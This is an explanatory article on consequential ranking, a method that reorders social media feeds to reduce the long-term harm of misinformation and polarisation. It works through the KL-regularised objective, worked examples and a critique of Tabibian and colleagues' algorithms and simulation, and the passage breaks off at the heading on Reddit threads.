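# Consequential ranking: ordering feeds for long-term welfare as well as engagement, and its use against misinformation and polarisation

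## What do ranking systems optimise, and what do they leave out?

Consequential ranking orders the posts in a social media feed by weighing what users will probably click, share or watch now against harm that may build up over many later rankings, such as the spread of misinformation, political polarisation and abuse. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues introduced the term in a preprint, *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare* (2019), and followed it with a conference paper, *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms* (2020). They criticised ordinary ranking models for maximising some measure of immediate utility. On social media, that measure is usually predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, shares, comments and viewing time that a post is likely to draw.

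### How a feed comes together

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2025 to trace how the platform builds its main timeline. When a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, makes some adjustments (by default, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score) and sorts the posts by total score. Filters can still remove posts flagged as spam or violent after this, and the system inserts advertisements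 last.

The score is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted probability of a reaction and each w is that reaction's weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like in the 2023 version of the algorithm. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying, the post scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. About two thirds of that comes from the reply, the least likely reaction. In August 2026 X published weights in which a reply counts for 5.0. Changing only that weight would lower the post's score to 0.12.

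The probabilities are forecasts that the company can check against what users go on to do, while the weights are a judgement about how much each reaction is worth. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 2023 code, notes that platforms tend to change the weights frequently.

Other large platforms work in broadly the same way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven of them. It describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms around it. Some of those terms are quality scores, such as estimates of how toxic or spammy a post is. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, also separates "core" from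 "full" ranking and quotes the verdict that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". A new ranking method should therefore be compared with a feed that already pushes some bad posts down.

When a ranking system adds its predictions together, many expected likes can make up for an absence of expected replies. Li and Gao think this favours dubious material. Among tweets from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on tweets linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for high-credibility ones. When they rebuilt X's algorithm in a simulation, changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between the two groups and sometimes widened it. Their explanation treats a reply as a sign of thought, although many people reply in anger. But whichever reactions one prefers, adding the predictions still lets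 a high number of one kind make up for a lack of another.

### The probability ranking principle

Sorting by predicted probability is older than social media. It comes from research on document search, where it is called the probability ranking principle. As stated in Van Rijsbergen's (1979) textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*, the principle is that a system will have the best overall effectiveness its data allow for the person searching if it lists documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance to that person and estimates those probabilities as accurately as the data allow. Tabibian and colleagues name this as one of the guiding principles behind modern ranking models. A feed sorted by predicted engagement applies it with engagement in place of relevance.

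The probability ranking principle holds only if the relevance of each document does not depend on the others. Van Rijsbergen reported the objection that reading one document may make the next more or less useful. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, also found that the major problem was treating each document independently of the rest. The principle can also be shown to be true only for a single query. It gives no guarantee for a range of separate queries, let alone for a long series of rankings in which each one changes the material that the next has to sort.

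That last gap matters little in a library catalogue, because putting a book at the top of a list does not change what the book is about. In a feed, a post's earlier position partly determines how often it has been shared, who has seen it and perhaps what they think. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, concluded that the only general solution would be to explore the effect of every possible ranking on the user. Nobody can test them all, since even ten posts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but Robertson and Belkin thought practical approximations were possible.

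Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which companies found the limits of short-run measures in their own data. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from its feed ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Experiments used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, so they would probably have led to the wrong choice in both cases.

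These companies, however, were tracking whether people kept using the service. A user can keep using a platform for years while coming to believe more false stories. It is also unclear whether engagement reflects what users value at all.

### How position feeds back

People give more attention to posts at the top of a feed, mostly without noticing. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and asked which posts they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the order within each set of ten posts, so that each post appeared at different ranks for different people. A post in the lower half of the feed had roughly 40% lower odds of selection than the same post in first place. Only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Rank made no measurable difference to how relevant,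 trustworthy or well made a post seemed. It also made no significant difference whether the screenshots showed the numbers of upvotes and comments, which suggests that hiding these counts would not by itself remove the advantage of a high rank.

This experiment used still images, so it tested only how position affects attention. In a ranking system, attention also affects later position. In notes to its May 2026 code, X lists engagement counts among the information that the system attaches to candidate posts. Chan and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the top post gets more engagement because it is at the top and then pulls further ahead. They cite an older experiment by Salganik and colleagues, in which separate groups of listeners developed their own music charts. Ranked lists made success more unequal, and a song's quality only partly explained how often people played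 it.

Suppose two posts about a town's tap water appear on the same morning: a rumour that the supply is poisoned, and a sober post from a local chemist with the latest test results. The ranking model correctly predicts that the rumour will draw slightly more shares, and puts it first. More people then see the rumour, and some share it. At the next ranking the rumour already has shares and the chemist's post has almost none, so the gap in their scores widens. By evening the rumour is far ahead, and the model's predictions have proved accurate partly because the ranking helped to bring the outcome about.

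If a moderator demotes a rumour in the evening, much of the town has already read it. Demoting it at breakfast would have spared more people and reduced engagement only slightly. But most rumours don't spread widely, and demoting all of them at breakfast would make many rankings worse for no benefit. The case for planning ahead therefore depends on being able to tell early which rumours will spread.

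### Three harms and the ways they accumulate

Tabibian and colleagues write that people blame rankings for misinformation, polarisation and degraded discourse, among other things. Such harm can add up, as when a rumour in the top slot misleads another batch of readers every hour, or it can compound, when harm now makes more harm likely later. If harm only adds up, a system can minimise it one ranking at a time. Planning ahead helps only when today's order changes the conditions tomorrow's ranking starts from.

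Misinformation compounds in the most visible way, through the posts themselves. Each share brings a post new readers and raises its chance of ranking high later. Platforms already hold the counts that record this.

Researchers in this field mostly study affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and their feelings towards the other side. They measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 30 has a gap of 50 points. The gap also shrinks if that person cools towards their own party, so a smaller gap does not always mean warmer feelings towards the other side. Feeds are suspected of widening the gap through repetition, since many posts could together change a person's feelings even if no single post has much effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021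 study of Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own, so a feed that rewards shares will tend to show more posts about the opposing side.

The same workshop concluded that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom change polarisation or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. This could be because polarisation builds up slowly or because feeds hardly affect it, and a short experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

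Degraded discourse (insults, abuse and generally coarser discussion) can build up through what people write. A hostile comment at the top of a thread may draw hostile replies, which then become candidates for ranking themselves. Writers also adapt to reward. Chan and colleagues mention research in which users who suddenly became popular went on to post more often and made their posts more like the ones that had drawn attention.

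### Describing the problem as a sequence of choices

Tabibian and colleagues describe a feed and its users as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which in the tap water story consists of the two posts, their share counts and an estimate of how likely each is to be false. The *action* is the order in which the feed shows the posts. The *transition* is the rule, usually partly random, by which the share counts change after users see that order. Each step has a *cost*, perhaps one point for every hour the rumour holds the top slot. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which costs are counted. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in any state, which for a feed is the ranking model.

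A Markov model makes the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state includes them. If the state holds share counts but no record of who has already read the rumour, the model will mispredict some later events. Tabibian and colleagues accept that with some choices of features their description of users is only an approximation. They also concede that in practice one can measure only a proxy for welfare, so the method can be no better than the proxy.

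A model that only minimised harm from rumours would put the most harmless posts at the top, which would make for a strange feed. The consequential ranking model therefore includes a penalty for departing from the original ranking model, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new ranking model p and an original one q, it is the sum, over every possible order y, of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when both models give each order the same probability.

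If the original model puts post A above post B nine times out of ten, a new model that does so eight times out of ten has a divergence of about 0.04 (using natural logarithms), and one that does so half the time has a divergence of about 0.51. The second shift is four times as large as the first, but its penalty is more than ten times as large. If the original model never produces a particular order, any new model that sometimes does has an infinite divergence from it. This is one reason the method works with rankings that have an element of chance.

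### Two questions to keep apart

A platform does not need any of this machinery to act on harm. It can give each post a harm score and move the high scorers lower in the feed without removing them, which is downranking. More generally it can re-order posts by any score it likes, with no model of what the ranking will cause later. That is one-step re-ranking, and the quality terms that platforms already use are of this kind. Hence there are two separate questions about consequential ranking:

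- Does altering a ranking reduce harm?
- Does planning several steps ahead reduce it further than one-step re-ranking does?

An experiment that compares an altered feed with the usual one can show that altering the feed helps, but not whether planning ahead does, even if it includes thousands of real users. Testing planning requires comparing two altered feeds that use the same harm scores and give up the same amount of engagement, where only one takes later rankings into account. Tabibian and colleagues set up a comparison close to this, between their models and a "greedy" rule that lowers risky posts by a fixed penalty.

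In practice, a one-step score may include a forecast of how widely a post will spread. The more that forecast depends on the position the post is about to get, the closer the ranking rule comes to planning.

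## How does a consequential ranking model work?

The method of Tabibian and colleagues adjusts a platform's existing ranking model by changing the probability of each ranking according to the harm it is likely to lead to. This requires a measure of the harm to welfare at each step and a forecast of how posts' features will change after users see a given ranking. The method can work from the original model's rankings alone, without information on how that model values engagement.

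### Posts, rankings and users' reactions

The state at time step t is a table X(t) with a row for every post and a column for every feature, such as share count. The action is the ranking y(t), and users' reactions to it change the table to X(t+1). A trajectory τ is the sequence of tables and rankings up to the last step, T.

The probability of a trajectory is a product, with two factors for each step:

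p(τ) = ∏ p(y(t) | X(t)) × p(X(t) | X(t−1), y(t−1))

The vertical bar means "given". The factor p(y(t) | X(t)) is the ranking model, and p(X(t) | X(t−1), y(t−1)) is the user dynamics. The platform can choose its ranking model but not the user dynamics. In the poisoned tap water example, it can decide how often to rank the rumour first at nine o'clock, but not how many readers will have shared it by ten.

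This formula rests on two independence assumptions. The first is that the ranking depends only on the present table. Tabibian and colleagues expect most engagement-based ranking models to satisfy this, and engineers can add any history their model uses to the table. The second is the Markov assumption, that the next table depends only on the present table and ranking. This depends on how people behave, so engineers cannot guarantee it by design. In their preprint, Tabibian and colleagues called the assumption natural because standard models of online activity also make it. In the conference paper, they were more cautious and hoped that later work could drop it. Adding features to the table makes the assumption more plausible, but each one makes the dynamics harder to estimate.

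The table describes posts but not their readers, so representing changes in users' tastes requires a different model. For simplicity, Tabibian and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the same ranking, roughly as on Reddit.

The algorithms need only a simulator that takes a table and a ranking and produces a plausible next table, not a formula for the user dynamics. A platform can build the simulator from its logs, but the logs record what happened after the original model's rankings. If that model nearly always put sensational posts near the top, the logs contain little evidence of how such a post would do in tenth place.

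### The Plackett-Luce ranking model

For the element of chance that the KL penalty requires, Tabibian and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each post a quality score and fills the places from the top down. The score is θ·X, a weighted sum of the post's features with weights θ (a neural network could supply it instead). At each place, a post that is still waiting gets the slot with probability

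exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the posts still waiting

Suppose exp(score) is 6 for one post, 3 for another and 1 for a third. The highest-scoring post takes first place with probability 6/10. If it does, the middle post takes second place with probability 3/4, so the order 6, 3, 1 has a probability of 0.45. The reverse order has a probability of 1/10 × 3/9, or about 0.03. Every order has a positive probability, so the KL divergence between any two such models is finite.

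Tabibian and colleagues left deterministic rankings, such as a plain sort by score, to future work. In their tests, they fitted a Plackett-Luce model to past rankings and treated this approximation as the original ranking model.

### What the new model minimises

Call the original ranking model p₀. The consequential ranking model is the p that minimises

E[c(τ)] + λ × KL(p ‖ p₀)

E means the average over the trajectories that p produces. The cost of a trajectory, c(τ), is the sum of its step costs, c(X(t), y(t)). A platform can choose any step cost that it can calculate from one table and one ranking. For example, it might count the probably false posts in the top three places.

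The KL divergence here compares whole trajectories, including users' reactions. But the user dynamics are the same under both models, so they cancel when one divides p(τ) by p₀(τ):

log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) = Σ log(p(y(t) | X(t)) / p₀(y(t) | X(t)))

The penalty is therefore the sum, over all steps, of how far the new ranking model departs from the original in the situations it brings about. It penalises changes to the rankings but adds nothing for the resulting changes in user behaviour, even if they are large. Developers fine-tune language models with an objective of the same form, maximising a reward minus a weighted KL divergence from the starting model.

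The trade-off weight λ sets how strongly the model penalises departures from p₀. The solution approaches p₀ as λ grows, and depends only on the cost as λ shrinks towards zero. The size of λ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the costs, because multiplying λ and every cost by ten leaves the rankings unchanged.

The objective also measures engagement only indirectly, using distance from the original ranking as a proxy for the engagement the platform gives up. This is reasonable if the original ranking is good at producing engagement. Otherwise, moving away from it may leave engagement unchanged or even increase it.

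### Solving the problem backwards

Tabibian and colleagues adapted their solution from *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), whose simplest example is a coin toss. Heads carries a penalty of 1 and tails carries none. A controller may bias the coin, but this adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a fair coin. Leaving the coin fair gives an expected total penalty of 0.50. Making it always land on tails gives 0.69, all from the divergence. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when heads comes up 27% of the time.

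To find that figure, multiply each original probability by exp(−cost) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.368 for heads and 0.5 × 1 for tails, and the first of these numbers is 27% of the sum. The same recipe works for any number of options and any λ, with exp(−cost/λ) as the multiplier. If q is the original distribution and G is the average of exp(−cost/λ) under q, then for any p

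E[cost] + λ × KL(p ‖ q) = λ × KL(p ‖ q × exp(−cost/λ)/G) − λ log G

The last term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the total is lowest when p = q × exp(−cost/λ)/G, and that minimum is −λ log G.

With several steps, the cost of a ranking has to include what it leads to. Let V(X, y) be the lowest expected total, counting both costs and penalties, from the present step to the end, if the platform shows ranking y when the table is X. At the last step nothing follows, so V is just c(X, y). One step earlier, V is the present cost plus the average, over users' possible reactions, of the best total available from there. The recipe from the coin toss supplies that best total, with V in place of the cost. This gives four formulas, which one applies in order from the last step back to the first:

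- Z(X, y) = exp(−V(X, y)/λ)
- G(X) = the average of Z(X, y) over the rankings that p₀ generates for X
- V(X, y) = c(X, y) − λ E[log G(X′)], where X′ is the next table and G comes from the next step
- p*(y | X) = p₀(y | X) × Z(X, y)/G(X)

Todorov calls Z the desirability. A ranking that leads to a lot of harm has a large V and a small Z, so the optimal model p* shows it less often than p₀ does. The optimal model also changes over time, because its choices affect fewer future steps as the horizon approaches. A platform whose feed never ends would have to keep moving the horizon forward.

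The formulas here correct errors in the equations in both versions of the paper. The recursion multiplies by λ where it should divide the cost by λ. The value of Z at the last step is given as −log c but should be exp(−c/λ), because Z is used as a weight and −log c is negative for any cost above 1. The paper's training step, described below, has a plus sign where it needs a minus.

### A worked example

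In a two-step example, either rumour A or post B takes the top slot at each step. A lowers welfare by 0.6 for each step it is on top, and B lowers it by 0.1. The original model puts A on top at step one with probability 0.7. At step two, that probability is 0.9 if A was on top at step one, because the position brought it shares, and 0.5 if B was. In this example, λ is 0.5.

The calculation begins at step two, where only the present cost matters. Z is exp(−0.6/0.5) = 0.301 for A and exp(−0.1/0.5) = 0.819 for B.

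- If A led before, G = 0.9 × 0.301 + 0.1 × 0.819 = 0.353. The optimal model puts A on top with probability 0.9 × 0.301/0.353 = 0.77, down from 0.9.
- If B led before, G = 0.5 × 0.301 + 0.5 × 0.819 = 0.560. The optimal model puts A on top with probability 0.27, down from 0.5. This is Todorov's coin again, since the gap in cost divided by λ is 1 in both cases.

At step one, the value V of each choice includes its future consequences. For A, V = 0.6 − 0.5 × log 0.353 = 1.121, and for B, V = 0.1 − 0.5 × log 0.560 = 0.390. Z is then 0.106 for A and 0.458 for B. The average of Z under p₀ is 0.7 × 0.106 + 0.3 × 0.458 = 0.212, so the optimal model puts A on top with probability 0.7 × 0.106/0.212 = 0.35.

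If step one counted only the present cost, the rumour's probability would be 0.7 × 0.301 divided by (0.7 × 0.301 + 0.3 × 0.819), or 0.46. Planning adds the later cost of showing the rumour at step one, which widens the cost gap between the two posts from 0.50 to 0.73.

| Rule | A on top at step one | Expected total cost | KL divergence from p₀ | Cost plus 0.5 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.700 | 0.940 | 0 | 0.940 |
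| Step one ignores the future | 0.462 | 0.681 | 0.216 | 0.789 |
| Planning | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.356 | 0.776 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.64 on A | 0.393 | 0.603 | 0.356 | 0.781 |

Nearly all of the apparent benefit of planning in this example comes from pushing the rumour down harder, which needs no forecast. Planning has an expected cost of 0.60, against 0.68 for ignoring the future, but it also departs further from the original ranking, and any rule can reduce harm by doing that. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, using a plain downranking rule that treats A as 0.64 worse than B at both steps, whatever happened before. This rule departs exactly as far from the original ranking as planning does, and its expected cost is 0.603, against 0.598 for planning.

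Planning helps more when posts that look equally bad now have different later effects. For example, a stale rumour C might be as false as A and do the same immediate harm, 0.6, but gain nothing from being ranked first. If C leads at step one, step two starts as though B had led, so C's value is 0.6 + 0.29 = 0.89, compared with 1.12 for A. A downranking rule based only on how false a post is would treat A and C alike. The optimal model downranks A more, so it uses its limited changes to the original ranking where they prevent more harm.

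The choice of λ strongly affects the ranking. With λ at 5, the optimal model still puts A on top at step one with probability 0.67, only slightly less than the original model. With λ at 0.1, the probability is 0.003. In other problems of this type, the change can be sudden. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) simulated hunters who could each catch a hare alone or cooperate to catch a more valuable stag. All of them went for hares when the penalty for departing from random movement was high, and most cooperated when it was low. In large groups, the switch came abruptly at a value of λ near 1. A platform's feed may therefore change suddenly even if the platform lowers λ gradually.

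### Algorithm 1: reweighting sampled trajectories

The backward calculation needs a value for every possible table and ranking, which is far too many for a real feed. Algorithm 1 avoids this by working with samples:

1. Simulate many trajectories with the original ranking model and the user dynamics.
2. Add up the cost c of each trajectory and give it the weight exp(−c/λ).
3. Divide the weights by their sum, and draw trajectories again in proportion to them.

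(Tabibian and colleagues also draw a separate batch to estimate the average weight, but their final division by the sum cancels that estimate.)

The idea comes from the same field as Todorov's coin. Kappen and colleagues, one of whom, Gómez, later worked on the ranking paper, showed that for a certain class of control problems the best distribution over futures is the uncontrolled distribution multiplied by exp(−cost) and rescaled. The worked example has only four possible trajectories, so one can do the reweighting by hand:

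| Top post at steps one and two | Probability under p₀ | Total cost | Weight | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.091 | 0.270 |
| A, then B | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.247 | 0.081 |
| B, then A | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.247 | 0.175 |
| B, then B | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.670 | 0.474 |

In the first two rows, A ranks first at step one, and the new probabilities of those rows add up to 0.351. The backward calculation gave the same answer. To rank a live feed this way, a platform could simulate futures from the current table, draw one with probability proportional to its weight, show its first ranking, and repeat the process after users react.

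Algorithm 1 can only choose among trajectories that the original model produces. With λ at 0.1, about 99% of the total weight in the example falls on the sequence "B, then B", which the original model generates 15% of the time. That is workable with two steps, but if the original model has an even chance of a harmless ranking at each of 20 steps, it produces a harmless sequence about once in a million attempts. Tabibian and colleagues found that the number of samples required became prohibitive as λ shrank and the intended change to the feed grew, and they could not run Algorithm 1 on their Reddit data at all.

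### Why luck spoils the reweighting

In the worked example, the ranking at step one fully determines the situation at the start of step two. Real users are less predictable, and whether a rumour spreads widely may depend on whether a celebrity happens to repost it. In such cases Algorithm 1 gives the wrong answer even with unlimited samples, because it reweights the chance events in each trajectory as well as the rankings.

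In an example with a single decision, λ is 0.5 and the original model is equally likely to put rumour A or post B on top. Putting B on top always gives a total cost of 0.6. Putting A on top gives a total cost of 0 if the rumour dies out and 2 if it spreads. These outcomes are equally likely, so A has an expected cost of 1 and is the worse choice.

The correct calculation averages the cost, then converts the average into a weight. The weights are exp(−1/0.5) = 0.135 for A and exp(−0.6/0.5) = 0.301 for B, so A ranks first 31% of the time. Algorithm 1 instead converts each trajectory's cost into a weight, then averages the weights. For A, trajectories in which the rumour doesn't spread get a weight of 1 and those in which it spreads get 0.018, for an average of 0.509. This exceeds B's 0.301, so the algorithm ranks the rumour first 63% of the time, more often than the original model did. The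 expected cost rises from 0.80 to 0.85, whereas the correct calculation would lower it to 0.72.

In the reweighted sample, 98% of the leading rumours fail to spread widely. But half of them still spread widely when the platform shows the resulting rankings to real users.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the same problem in a wider family of methods, which choose actions by inferring what an agent would probably have done given that things turned out well. When outcomes are random, one very good possibility can dominate the calculation even if terrible ones are more likely, and this makes the agent seek risk. Levine explains that the calculation works as if the agent partly controlled its surroundings, and so could take risky actions and then remove the bad outcomes. The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and vary only the agent's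 choices.

The recursion for V already does this, because it averages log G over users' reactions, which amounts to using the geometric mean of G. Algorithm 1 in effect takes the logarithm of the arithmetic mean instead. The two means are equal when there is only one possible reaction, or when every reaction leads to the same G. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is larger, so Algorithm 1 overestimates the value of uncertain prospects. It is guaranteed to be exact only when transitions are deterministic, though it can be exact by coincidence when they are random.

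Erring in this direction is awkward for misinformation, because most rumours die out and a few do great damage. A rumour with a 99% chance of doing no harm and a 1% chance of doing 50 units of harm has an expected harm of 0.5, but with λ at 0.5 Algorithm 1 treats that harm as about 0.005.

Todorov's coin is random too, yet reweighting gives the right answer there because the controller sets the coin's odds and is penalised for changing them. In this type of problem, which Todorov had introduced in *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, the equation for Z becomes linear and much easier to solve. Todorov used it to approximate the shortest routes through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times as fast as with a standard method. A platform that ranks posts has less power than Todorov's controller, because it sets the odds of each ranking but not the odds of each reaction. Kappen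 and colleagues noted that their solution doesn't work for many control problems, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) assumes deterministic transitions when it applies trajectory weighting to a randomised policy.

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, make the difference exact by penalising changes to the policy and changes to the dynamics separately. Forbidding any change to the dynamics gives Tabibian and colleagues' objective. Allowing such changes, with the same penalty as changes to the policy, gives the risk-seeking problem that trajectory weighting solves. The two problems coincide when the dynamics are deterministic.

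Bhole and colleagues also describe the two solutions as different approximations to one target, the reweighted distribution over trajectories. When users respond randomly, no ranking model can reproduce this target, because the reweighting also makes their responses more favourable than they really are. The consequential objective minimises KL(p ‖ target) over ranking models p, while trajectory weighting minimises KL(target ‖ p). The two solutions differ because KL divergence is not symmetrical.

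Tabibian and colleagues call the output of Algorithm 1 optimal, but this is not strictly correct in their simulation, because it replaces a random number of posts at each step. Simulating many reactions to each candidate ranking and averaging before taking exponentials could fix the algorithm. Over several steps, however, this requires simulations within simulations, and the computation grows very quickly.

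### Algorithm 2: training a ranking model

Algorithm 2 settles for the best ranking model of a given form. It chooses a family of models, such as Plackett-Luce, and adjusts the weights θ little by little:

1. Simulate a batch of trajectories with the current model p_θ and the user dynamics.
2. Score each trajectory as S = c(τ) + λ log(p_θ(τ)/p₀(τ)), where a high score is bad.
3. Work out which small change in θ would make each trajectory more probable. This direction is the gradient of log p_θ(τ).
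4. Multiply each direction by (S + λ), average over the batch, and move θ a small distance the opposite way.

This is a policy gradient method, a standard technique in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error). It makes trajectories with bad scores less probable relative to the others. The λ added to S makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1, which makes the gradients of their logarithms average to zero.

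In the second step of the worked example, suppose B led before, so the original model gives each post an even chance of leading. Let θ be A's score minus B's, which starts at 0. The direction that makes A's lead more probable is +0.5, and the direction for B's lead is −0.5. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.125. With a step size of 1, θ falls to −0.125 and A's chance of leading drops from 0.50 to 0.47. Further steps bring θ to −1, where A's chance is 0.27, which matches the exact solution. With the plus sign printed in the paper, the first step would have raised A's chance to 0.53.

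For a Plackett-Luce model with many posts, the direction is easy to compute. At each place in the ranking, it is the features of the post that took the place, minus the average features of all the posts then available, weighted by their chances of taking it. (The printed version of this formula has θ where the features of the chosen post should stand.)

Algorithm 2 avoids Algorithm 1's mistake about luck because it averages the costs themselves, so a trajectory in which a rumour happens to take off counts in full. But a batch can miss rare events. Tibabian and colleagues used batches of 50 trajectories in their simulation, and a disaster that occurs in one trajectory in a hundred would be absent from about 60% of such batches. Updates from those batches would not account for the disaster, and a batch that did include it would produce a sudden large correction.

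The score S also adds noise because it covers a whole trajectory, so a ranking at the last step is penalised for harm done at the first. Levine's version of the method scores each action only by what comes after it, and subtracts a baseline so that results have much effect only when they are better or worse than usual. Tabibian and colleagues mention that such improvements are available.

The Plackett-Luce form also restricts what the new model can do. Suppose the cost depends only on which post is first, and only one step remains. The optimal model would then lower a rumour's chance of coming first without changing the relative odds of the orders below first place. A Plackett-Luce model has one score for each post, so lowering the rumour's score to keep it out of first place also tends to move it from second to third. This second change takes the model further from the original ranking without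 reducing the cost. The model that Tabibian and colleagues trained also keeps the same weights θ throughout, while the optimal model changes as the horizon approaches.

Once trained, the model takes little compute to run. It scores each post and samples an order from those scores, without simulating future outcomes when it ranks. In this respect it resembles ordinary downranking. The planning happens only during training, through the choice of weights, and experiments are needed to test whether those weights work better than a penalty set by hand.

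### Which model counts as the original?

Platforms retrain their ranking models often, so a platform might replace its feed with a consequential ranking model, treat that model as the new original, p₀, and apply the method again with the same λ. Each round looks modest because the penalty measures only the distance from the previous version. But Bhole and colleagues prove that in a procedure of this kind the expected cost never rises from one round to the next, and that repeating it leads back to the problem without the penalty.

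In the example with two posts and two steps, five rounds with λ at 0.5 have the same effect as one round with λ at 0.1. The chance that A leads at step one falls from 0.70 to 0.003, although no single round would have seemed drastic. A platform that wants λ to keep its meaning has to keep measuring departures from the original p₀, or from a separate model that it continues to train on engagement alone.

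## Did planning ahead work on simulated posts and Reddit threads?

Tabibian and colleagues (2020) tested consequential ranking on simulated posts and on old Reddit threads. In both tests, it kept harmful material out of the top slot better than a simple downranking rule that gave up the same amount of utility. This is some evidence that re-ranking can reduce harm, as they measured it, but much weaker evidence that planning ahead helps, because in the simulation a post's position hardly affected its later popularity, and in the Reddit test it could not affect anything that happened later.

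### Simulated posts

Each simulated feed held four posts and ran for 20 steps. Each post was equally likely to be high-risk (a 0.6 probability of being misinformation) or low-risk (a 0.1 probability) and, independently, equally likely to be viral or non-viral. The ranking models received each post's risk and current share rate, but not whether it was misinformation. After each step, the simulation replaced the lowest-ranked posts with new ones. The number replaced was random and averaged one.

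The original ranking model ordered posts by share rate. Utility was the Kendall tau correlation between a model's ranking and a strict sort by shares, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Harm was the fraction of steps at which the top post really was misinformation. The original model ignored risk, so its harm should be about 35%. Always ranking a low-risk post first would lower that to 10%.

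Tabibian and colleagues compared three alternatives:

- the "optimal" model, which they implemented by reweighting simulated trajectories (Algorithm 1);
- a Plackett-Luce model that they trained step by step (Algorithm 2);
- the greedy rule, which subtracts a fixed multiple of a post's risk from its score.

They tuned all three to the same narrow band of utility, using three bands between 0.852 and 0.882, and repeated each experiment 8,000 times. The optimal model put the least misinformation at the top of the feed, and both consequential models did better than the greedy rule.

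Comparing models at equal utility is the right approach, but this comparison put the greedy rule at a disadvantage. Its weight on shares stayed at 20 while its penalty for risk varied, whereas training could change both weights. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number keeps the posts' scores in the same order and only makes the ranking more or less random. So as long as the trained model's weight on shares is positive, the model is a fixed-penalty rule with a different amount of randomness. A platform could find the same weights by tuning two numbers, without forecasting anything.

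### Why viral risky posts sank further

As λ fell and the optimal model gave more weight to harm, misinformation in the top places became rarer among viral posts than among non-viral ones. The greedy rule did not produce this difference. Tabibian and colleagues had expected this, because pushing down a risky viral post prevents more harm. If it stays in the feed, it will probably take the top slot over the next step or two, while a risky non-viral post will seldom get there if anything more popular is available.

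The simulation's formula for sharing shows how much of this depends on ranking. A post's next share rate is

exp(−2 × steps since its first ranking) × (current rate + virality + position bonus)

Virality is 10 for a viral post and 0.1 for a non-viral one. The position bonus runs from 0.08 in first place to 0.02 in fourth. Ranking a new viral post first instead of last therefore raises its next share rate from 10.02 to 10.08, or by less than 1%. (In the preprint's version of the formula, the bonus has the wrong sign and favours lower places.)

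Position has a much larger effect on whether a post survives. The post in last place has a 63% chance of dropping out after each step, compared with about 2% for the post in first place. Planning could help by moving a risky new post to the bottom before its shares take off. But this is closer to deleting the post than to downranking it, since most posts sent to the bottom soon drop out.

The optimal model's results also have a problem. Algorithm 1 selects among trajectories that the original model generated. One step after a viral post appears, the original model scores it at about 200, against less than 4 for a non-viral post of the same age, so it almost never ranks the viral post lower. Algorithm 1 can still find low-cost trajectories by favouring those in which the viral posts happened to be low-risk.

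For example, a viral post that leads for two of the 20 steps adds 0.06 to the average cost if it is high-risk and 0.01 if it is low-risk. With λ at 0.1, reweighting would reduce the proportion of high-risk posts among such posts from 50% to 38%, even if the ranking model had no influence. Some of the optimal model's apparent success, including with viral posts, may therefore be due to the luck described earlier. A fairer test would apply its rankings to newly generated posts.

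### Reddit threads

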